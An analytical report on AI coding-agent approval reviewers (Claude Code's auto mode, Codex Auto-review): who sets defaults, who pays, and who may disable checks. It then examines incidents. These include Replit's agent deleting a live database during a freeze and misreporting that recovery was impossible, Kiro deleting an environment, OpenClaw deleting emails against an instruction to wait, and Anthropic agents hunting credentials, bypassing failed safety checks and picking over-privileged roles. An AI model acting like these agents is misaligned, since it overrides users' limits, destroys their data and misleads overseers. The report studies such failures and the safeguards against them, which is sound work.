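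The engineers Vorwerck interviewed still review some actions themselves. Zhou goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the business-software company Gusto, checks every call when he works on production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three reserve their attention for the few actions that could embarrass them or do expensive damage. They are experienced engineers, though, and a beginner may not recognise when to switch to manual approval.

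Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May contained an auto mode denial. False blocks alone could produce that number. At the 0.4% false-block rate Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 reviewed actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial. Gusto and Anthropic both treat the figure as proof that the reviewer is useful. It may be, but someone would have to read the denials to find out how many were right.

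### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. In the desktop app, an administrator had to make it available first. Anthropic presented it mainly as a safer alternative to bypass mode and still recommended running it in isolated environments. Auto mode reached the individual Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026).

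In August, Anthropic changed the comparison, justifying auto mode as the default on individual and Team plans by arguing that it was at least as safe as an average user answering prompts. Anthropic initially excluded Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through other cloud providers, to give their administrators time to review the change. By late November, the default covered them too, according to Anthropic's documentation.

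Anthropic let users who had already chosen another default keep it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to change it. This respects both people who want to approve every command and people whose default is bypass mode.

Codex's reviewer was still not the default in October 2026. Users had to select it by choosing "Approve for me" in a menu, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. In September, the desktop app's menu did not list that choice until the user enabled it in the settings, and OpenAI recommended starting with manual approval for most tasks.

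This is a cautious position for a company that trusts the reviewer with its own work. By the end of April, Auto-review mode accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. Trębacz and colleagues called it a "safer default" for coding agents. The sandbox may explain the difference, because it means Codex users see fewer prompts. Claude Code's old default stopped for every shell command and file edit, so Anthropic had a stronger reason to replace it.

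| | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, latest documentation from June to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides by default in an interactive session | The model reviewer | The user, when an action would leave the sandbox |
| Charge for reviews | None on individual and Team plans; on other accounts, none if the server does the review | None for users signed in with a ChatGPT account |
| Can a user stop using the reviewer? | Yes | Yes, unless the employer requires it |
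| Can an employer forbid the reviewer? | Yes | Yes |
| Can an employer require the reviewer? | Partly: it can set the starting mode and forbid bypass mode, but users can return to manual approval | Yes |

### Who pays for the reviews

At launch, Anthropic warned that auto mode might slightly increase a customer's token use and costs. On 7 August, it stopped charging subscribers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for reviews, a week before it made auto mode their default. If it had kept charging for reviews after that, subscribers would have paid extra for a feature they hadn't chosen.

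According to Anthropic's documentation, separate requests to the classifier still count towards usage for enterprise customers and developers who pay by the token. If the server reviews actions as part of the requests that run the agent, there are no separate requests to charge for. A company whose network gateway strips out the server's reviews may therefore start paying for separate ones. Claude Code shows a notice when it falls back to billable requests.

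How much of a customer's allowance the checks use also depends on the product. Anthropic says auto mode in Claude in Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, uses more of the allowance than the other modes. Even a small difference gives customers who often reach the limit a reason to choose the riskier "Skip all approvals" setting, which removes the automatic checks and could let them get more work out of the same subscription.

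OpenAI doesn't count Auto-review's checks towards the usage limits of anyone signed in with a ChatGPT account. Developers who use Codex with an API key are billed by the token, and this exemption doesn't cover them.

Free reviews fit the earlier calculation, in which most of a vendor's gain came from sparing users the prompts. The vendor doesn't necessarily earn more from longer sessions, because a subscriber pays a fixed fee and an agent that works all night can cost the vendor money up to the subscriber's usage limit. The vendor may still profit if the convenience attracts customers or leads them to buy a larger plan.

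### Who may turn the check off

Users, administrators and Anthropic can all turn auto mode off. When Anthropic does so from its own servers, sessions start in manual mode. An administrator's decision to disable auto mode originally affected only new sessions, but now a session already running in auto mode also leaves it when the new setting arrives.

Administrators can forbid bypass mode separately, which matters more for safety. If they don't, a user who wants it sees a dialog the first time and has to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. Claude Code doesn't ask again, so a single click may shift blame to the user for years of sessions. The more useful restriction is that a project's own files cannot put a session into bypass mode, so a developer who downloads somebody else's code doesn't also inherit that person's choice to skip permission checks.

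An employer has more control in Codex. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a setting that makes Auto-review compulsory and another that rules out full access. An administrator can combine them so that nobody in the company can approve a request to leave the sandbox without the reviewer's agreement. Codex can fetch these rules from OpenAI's servers, but in June, if the fetch failed and the machine had no valid saved copy, Codex carried on without them. The rule requiring the reviewer could therefore be lost, even though the reviewer itself refuses an action when it can't reach a verdict. An employer can avoid this by installing the rules on each machine.

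One of two exceptions to Claude Code's auto mode default applies to organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Their interactive sessions start in manual mode, although users can still switch to auto or even bypass mode. This is odd if auto mode is safer than a typical user, as Anthropic claims. A hospital may have legal reasons to want a named employee responsible for each approval, but that doesn't make the approvals more careful.

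Scripted runs, which another program starts with nobody watching, also begin in manual mode, but the mode works differently there. According to Anthropic, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the customer has allowed it in advance or supplied a program to answer the request. The customer therefore writes the check. Before version 2.1.302, some of these runs could start in auto mode, for example if the customer had turned off usage-data reporting. For those runs, Anthropic has replaced a model's judgment with a stricter rule, which causes more jobs to fail.

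### Actions a user cannot simply approve

Claude Code has hard blocks, and OpenAI says Codex's policy can likewise prevent users from overruling some kinds of denial. Neither vendor can stop users from typing the command themselves, so these limits restrict only what the agent may do on their behalf.

Anthropic's Claude Code has a separate safeguard for commands that would delete a user's home folder, the whole project folder or the root of the file system. It tries to recognise these commands with fixed rules, and no allow rule can approve one it recognises. By default, auto mode doesn't send them to its classifier. In a terminal, it asks the user, and the command doesn't run if nobody answers within two minutes.

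Anthropic argues at length that people are poor at answering prompts, yet it relies on a person to check perhaps the most destructive command an agent can issue. This is more defensible than it sounds, because the prompts should be rare enough that users are less likely to get used to them, and an unanswered prompt counts as a refusal. But a user who clicks "allow" out of habit could still lose everything in the folder, and the tester study gives no reason to think that habitual approval would be unusual.

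The same protection applies in bypass mode, but from version 2.1.311 a user can turn it off by setting a variable called CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS. The deletions then run without a prompt. Anthropic made the variable hard to set by accident, since it works only if the user supplies it when starting the program. It also has no effect if an employer has a rule that blocks shell commands or requires approval for them. Still, the variable suggests that some customers wanted to remove even this check, and that Anthropic preferred to let them.

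### Safety or fewer interruptions

Both companies say they want safety and convenience, and a reviewer usually provides some of each. The two goals conflict for people in bypass mode, so the companies' priorities are easier to see there. Anthropic invites these users to switch modes but lets them decline. OpenAI keeps full access out of the desktop app's menu until the user enables it in settings, and warns that full access significantly increases the risk of data loss. Neither company requires individuals to use the reviewer, which fits the earlier calculation.

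The design of Claude Code's prompts also favors fewer interruptions. When Claude Code asks about a shell command, one option both approves the command and switches to auto mode. When it asks the user to approve a plan, the first option listed normally starts auto mode. Users see these offers when they are most annoyed by being asked. A vendor concerned only with safety might instead make the offer to someone about to write a broad allow rule.

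Trębacz and colleagues argue that annoyance with prompts drives users to riskier settings, and the figures on allow rules support them. If they are right, reducing interruptions is a safety measure. But this justifies a reviewer only if the reviewer stops enough dangerous actions to make up for those that attentive users would have caught.

OpenAI has sometimes accepted more interruptions. Its September release notes for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, describe extra monitoring for cases where an agent may have misread its instructions, such as misreading "clean up old branches". OpenAI says the monitoring can pause or stop a conversation so that the user can decide what to do.

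Customers object more readily when a vendor's check adds work. In July 2026, GitHub began automatically requesting a Copilot review of proposed code changes in any project that turned on its Code Quality service. Customers complained that adding a reviewer should be their choice, and GitHub (2026) reversed the default within three weeks. GitHub later let Copilot's approval count towards the number required to merge a change, but it left the feature off by default and let administrators decide whether to turn it on (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). These tools review finished code, so the cases aren't exact parallels, but they suggest that auto mode's default was easier to introduce because it removed prompts.

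### How common built-in reviewers are

Most agent products still have no published reviewer of this kind. Wang and colleagues found none among the 21 they surveyed in spring 2026. Besides Anthropic and OpenAI, at least two suppliers have now documented something similar. One is Snowflake, which still recommended its ordinary approval prompts for everyday use. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, has a mode in which a reviewer checks any command not already allowed by the user's list. According to its documentation, the reviewer refers a command to a person when it can't safely approve it.

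Other products offer only approval prompts, lists of allowed commands and a way to bypass approval. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* describes three modes for its coding agent. One asks before every action, one automatically allows read-only actions and listed commands, and one bypasses approval. A user who tires of prompts therefore has to list more commands or bypass approval altogether. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code lets a user turn off confirmation prompts in every project at once. Its *Manage approvals and permissions* says that a warning appears the first time, and suggests a session-only setting for anyone who doesn't need more.

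Customers have little information for comparing these products. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents in their index had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders. The index describes products as they were at the end of 2025, before auto mode and Auto-review existed, and some vendors may test without publishing the results. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose far more than most vendors, and they receive most of the criticism in this field because critics need published figures, such as miss rates, to work from.

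## Incidents and how responsibility was assigned

Public reports of accidents, unlike miss rates, give some idea of who takes the blame when an agent destroys something. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In one report, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear a project's cache, and it wiped an entire drive. In another, Anthropic's Cowork made empty copies of 110 legal documents and then deleted the originals.

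The researchers looked for causes in the model, in the software that runs its commands, and in the user's review of those commands. The vendor normally supplies the software, including its prompts, filters and sandbox. Many reports had several causes, so the counts overlap.

| Contributing cause | Reports, out of 290 | Main kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | 218 | A safeguard failed (147); a fixed policy was too loose or too strict (130) |
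| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); instructions not followed (56); prompt injection (21) |
| User review | 105 | Actions auto-approved (80); prompt did not show what would happen (31) |

In 31 of the 105 reports in the last row, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. The vendor designs that prompt, so not all of the reports are cases of careless users. One user complained that Claude Code's notifications asked for approval without naming the tool or the command. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without approval, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the number of prompts.

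Sometimes both the vendor and the user contributed. A user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its delete protection only because it got in the way of an ordinary job, cleaning up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### How the researchers gathered the reports

Zhong and colleagues took 205 of the 290 reports from GitHub, where users tell a program's developers about faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security vulnerabilities. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

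Of the 290 reports, only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it hurt anyone. The researchers counted causes across all the reports, so readers can't tell from the totals how often user review contributed to actual harm.

The study also cannot give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without an accident. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, which could mean that Claude Code is more dangerous, that more people use it, or that its users are more likely to report accidents on GitHub.

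Users had auto-approved actions in 28% of the reports in the collection, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The similarity of these figures doesn't show that turning off prompts makes no difference, because the reports cover 13 products, many describe no accident, and people who knowingly accepted a risk may be less inclined to report the result.

The figures on severity have a similar bias. Where the researchers could tell, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss, and 83% of users noticed the harm immediately. People who restored their files in a minute had little reason to write a report, so the 40% is probably too high for accidents in general. People who never noticed the harm couldn't report it, so the 83% is probably too high as well.

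The collection is good evidence of how prompts, command filters and sandboxes fail. It is little help in judging built-in reviewers, because it ends in the month that Anthropic announced auto mode.

### Undoing the damage

Zhong and colleagues propose another kind of check, a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets it restore an earlier state. Undoing a change doesn't help once an agent has read a password, so YoloFS asks the user before a command reads or changes anything in a sensitive location.

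The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as normal, including the deletion of a source folder during a deployment. The user could still have rejected those changes at the end, but only if they noticed them.

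On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required an average of 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rates were almost identical. YoloFS's designers wrote the tasks and ran the comparison, which used Claude Code's approval prompts rather than its auto mode.

YoloFS works with agents from several vendors, so a deployer could add it without waiting for any of them. But it can only restore files on the user's own machine, so it wouldn't have helped in three well-known accidents in which agents deleted a company's live database, a cloud computing environment and the contents of an inbox.

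### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and Replit's product had no way to enforce it, so Lemkin was relying solely on the agent's obedience to protect his customers' data. The app also used a single database for both testing and live data. Lemkin hadn't realised this, so he had no reason to set up a separate one.

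Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible", Fortune (2025) reported. He didn't blame Lemkin, and according to NDTV he also promised a refund and an investigation.

Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him he couldn't restore the database. The Stack dismissed the affair as largely a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent. He accepted part of that criticism, telling Fortune that he now knew to challenge such claims. Still, a customer who can't rely on what the agent says about the product needs another source of information in an emergency. Replit responded by giving the agent access to its internal documentation on backups.

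Replit's main change was to separate the development database from the live one. As of November 2026, Replit's *Development and production databases* says that the agent can read a copy of the live data but cannot change the live database itself. This is a much stronger protection than the freeze because it works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

The user still decides whether changes to the database's structure go live. When the agent changes the structure of the test database, for example by removing a column, the change reaches the live database the next time the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval. An approval prompt is more likely to work here than in the middle of a coding session, because it appears once per release and the user can inspect the result first.

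Masad had said the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically", and SaaStr expected Replit to move existing apps to the new setup automatically. Sixteen months later, Replit still warned that some apps might use an older setup in which testing and live data share a database. Replit also added a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. Lemkin welcomed it but pointed out that it wouldn't enforce a freeze while the agent was working.

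### Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, an outage in mainland China interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed sources. The sources said Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026).

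The Verge reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it makes changes. In this incident, it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, and a human error had made those permissions broader than expected.

Amazon blamed the outage on "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. It argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It also called the event extremely limited and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

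Amazon's account explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so. An engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, but might well have looked for a less drastic fix. If agents are more likely than people to choose drastic options, permissions that are safe enough for an engineer may be too broad for an agent acting on the engineer's behalf. The agent's designer is partly responsible for any such tendency, even when someone else grants the permissions.

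Amazon also had a commercial reason to blame the configuration, because it sells Kiro to other companies. But it was not passing a loss on to a customer. Amazon was the vendor, the deployer and the engineer's employer, so it was responsible for the outage whatever the cause.

Amazon named only one new safeguard, mandatory peer review for access to production systems. It mentioned others without describing them, so it may also have changed Kiro. Peer review is a human check supplied by the deployer, and it could work better than approval prompts because the colleague reviewing the request wasn't already involved in the work. But if colleagues approve only the access and not what the agent does with it, the agent could still do something destructive with the permissions they approved.

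The two sides also disagree about whether this was an isolated case. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* reports that Amazon engineers told the Financial Times about another disruption, involving the company's Q Developer assistant. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

### An inbox and an instruction to wait

Summer Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job includes making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she asked the AI agent OpenClaw to go through her main inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails.

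Yue was watching and tried to intervene, so inattention was not the problem. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her messages ordering the agent to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. Approval fatigue was not the problem either, because the agent never asked her to approve the deletions.

According to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*, the failure happened during compaction, when the agent was condensing a long conversation. The instruction to wait was probably lost during this step. Zhong and colleagues found lost instructions in 28 of their 290 reports. They point out that a better model can't solve this problem by itself, because the instruction is no longer there to follow.

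Yue had first tried the agent on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks. This was a sensible precaution, but the test inbox was smaller and may never have triggered compaction. Even a long test reveals little about a failure that occurs only under conditions the test didn't include.

Yan cites the case as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language may not be enforced, and that a person may intervene too late once an agent has started. A built-in reviewer that reads the condensed conversation could also miss Yue's request that the agent wait, though its default rules might still block a mass deletion.

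The simplest protection would have been to let the agent read Yue's email but not delete it, since she had asked for suggestions. She could have set this limit herself if her email service allowed it, or OpenClaw could have blocked deletions until she approved a list. But a user who has just written "don't action until I tell you to" could reasonably think she has already set the limit.

OpenClaw is open-source, so it had no vendor in the usual sense to accept or deny fault. Yue described the experience as a lesson for herself. Fortune (2026) quoted her post, which began, "Nothing humbles you like telling your OpenClaw 'Confirm before acting'". If someone with her expertise relied on such an instruction, vendors should expect ordinary users to do so too.

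### Mishaps inside Anthropic

Like Amazon, Anthropic uses the coding agent it sells. Besides the deleted branches, Anthropic has recorded an agent uploading an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and agents trying to restructure a production database. In other examples adapted from its log, an agent searched for unused credentials after a login error, and another tried to continue a deployment after a safety check failed.

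Anthropic attributed the mishaps it listed to the model being "overeager", whereas Amazon had blamed a person's permissions. Anthropic could also have described some of them as access-control failures, because an agent can only try to restructure a production database if something lets it connect to one. Each company's explanation suited the occasion, since Amazon was responding to a newspaper that had blamed its product, while Anthropic was introducing a reviewer designed to restrain an overeager model.

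When its own staff use the agent, Anthropic bears nearly all of the losses, not the 2% assumed in the earlier economic example. It made auto mode the default for all internal use of Claude Code, which suggests that it considers the reviewer worthwhile even when its own work is at stake. But its employees also benefit from fewer interruptions, so the decision isn't purely about safety.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

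- After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs running on hundreds of processors.
- Asked to set up read-only access to billing information, Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account.

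Anthropic says that in each case Claude then found a safer approach or consulted the user. These examples from real work show that an agent can attempt something very damaging even at the company that trained it, and that a reviewer can recognise such an attempt in time.

But these examples don't show how often a reviewer catches dangerous actions. Three examples could come from a reviewer that caught three out of four dangerous actions or three out of three hundred. A vendor also chooses which examples to publish, and it is more likely to announce a disaster its product prevented than one it missed. Anthropic's 17% miss rate on real overreach is more informative, despite the small sample, because it includes the failures.

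It is also unclear what would have happened without auto mode. An engineer might have refused the mass shutdown if Claude Code had asked, or the cluster might have rejected it. In the billing example, the cloud account might have had its own rule against creating powerful roles. To measure the reviewer's contribution, Anthropic would have to say how many of the actions it blocked would otherwise have done damage.

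The billing example resembles the mistake that Amazon blamed for its outage, which was that a role had more permissions than intended. A reviewer can catch this mistake while an agent is choosing the role. If the role is already too broad when the agent starts work, as Amazon said it was with Kiro, the reviewer has to recognise the destructive command instead.

### Who took the blame and what changed

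Replit accepted fault for damage that its standard setup had allowed. Amazon blamed an engineer's unusually broad permissions. The OpenAI lead who responded to reports of GPT-5.6 deleting files similarly pointed to users who had turned on full access. Vendors may be more willing to accept fault when the customer used the product as supplied, but three public statements are too few to establish a general rule, and private settlements might never make the news.

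This division makes some sense because the vendor chooses the default setup and the customer chooses to change it. It becomes less fair when the default is so inconvenient that many customers predictably abandon it. The Cursor user chose to turn off delete protection, but Cursor could have foreseen that people would sometimes need to delete files. Yue's case doesn't fit the division, since the accounts of it don't mention her switching off any protection.

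The companies' remedies also differed. Replit could rule out a repeat of its accident by narrowing access, because its agent doesn't need to change live data to build an app. Amazon added human review, perhaps because some of its engineers' work requires changes to production systems. Anthropic's reviewer covers a wider range of mishaps, many of them involving systems that the agent needs to reach. Relying on a model's judgment is easier to justify in those cases than in one like Replit's, where the vendor could remove the dangerous permission.

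None of the three companies presented a sandbox as its main remedy. An ordinary sandbox would have done little in these cases if the user had let the agent reach the database, cloud environment or inbox from inside it. Replit's separate test database comes closest to a sandbox, since the agent can make mistakes there without touching live data. Replit made that change eight months before Anthropic announced auto mode, so the change does not show that Replit compared the two approaches and rejected a reviewer.
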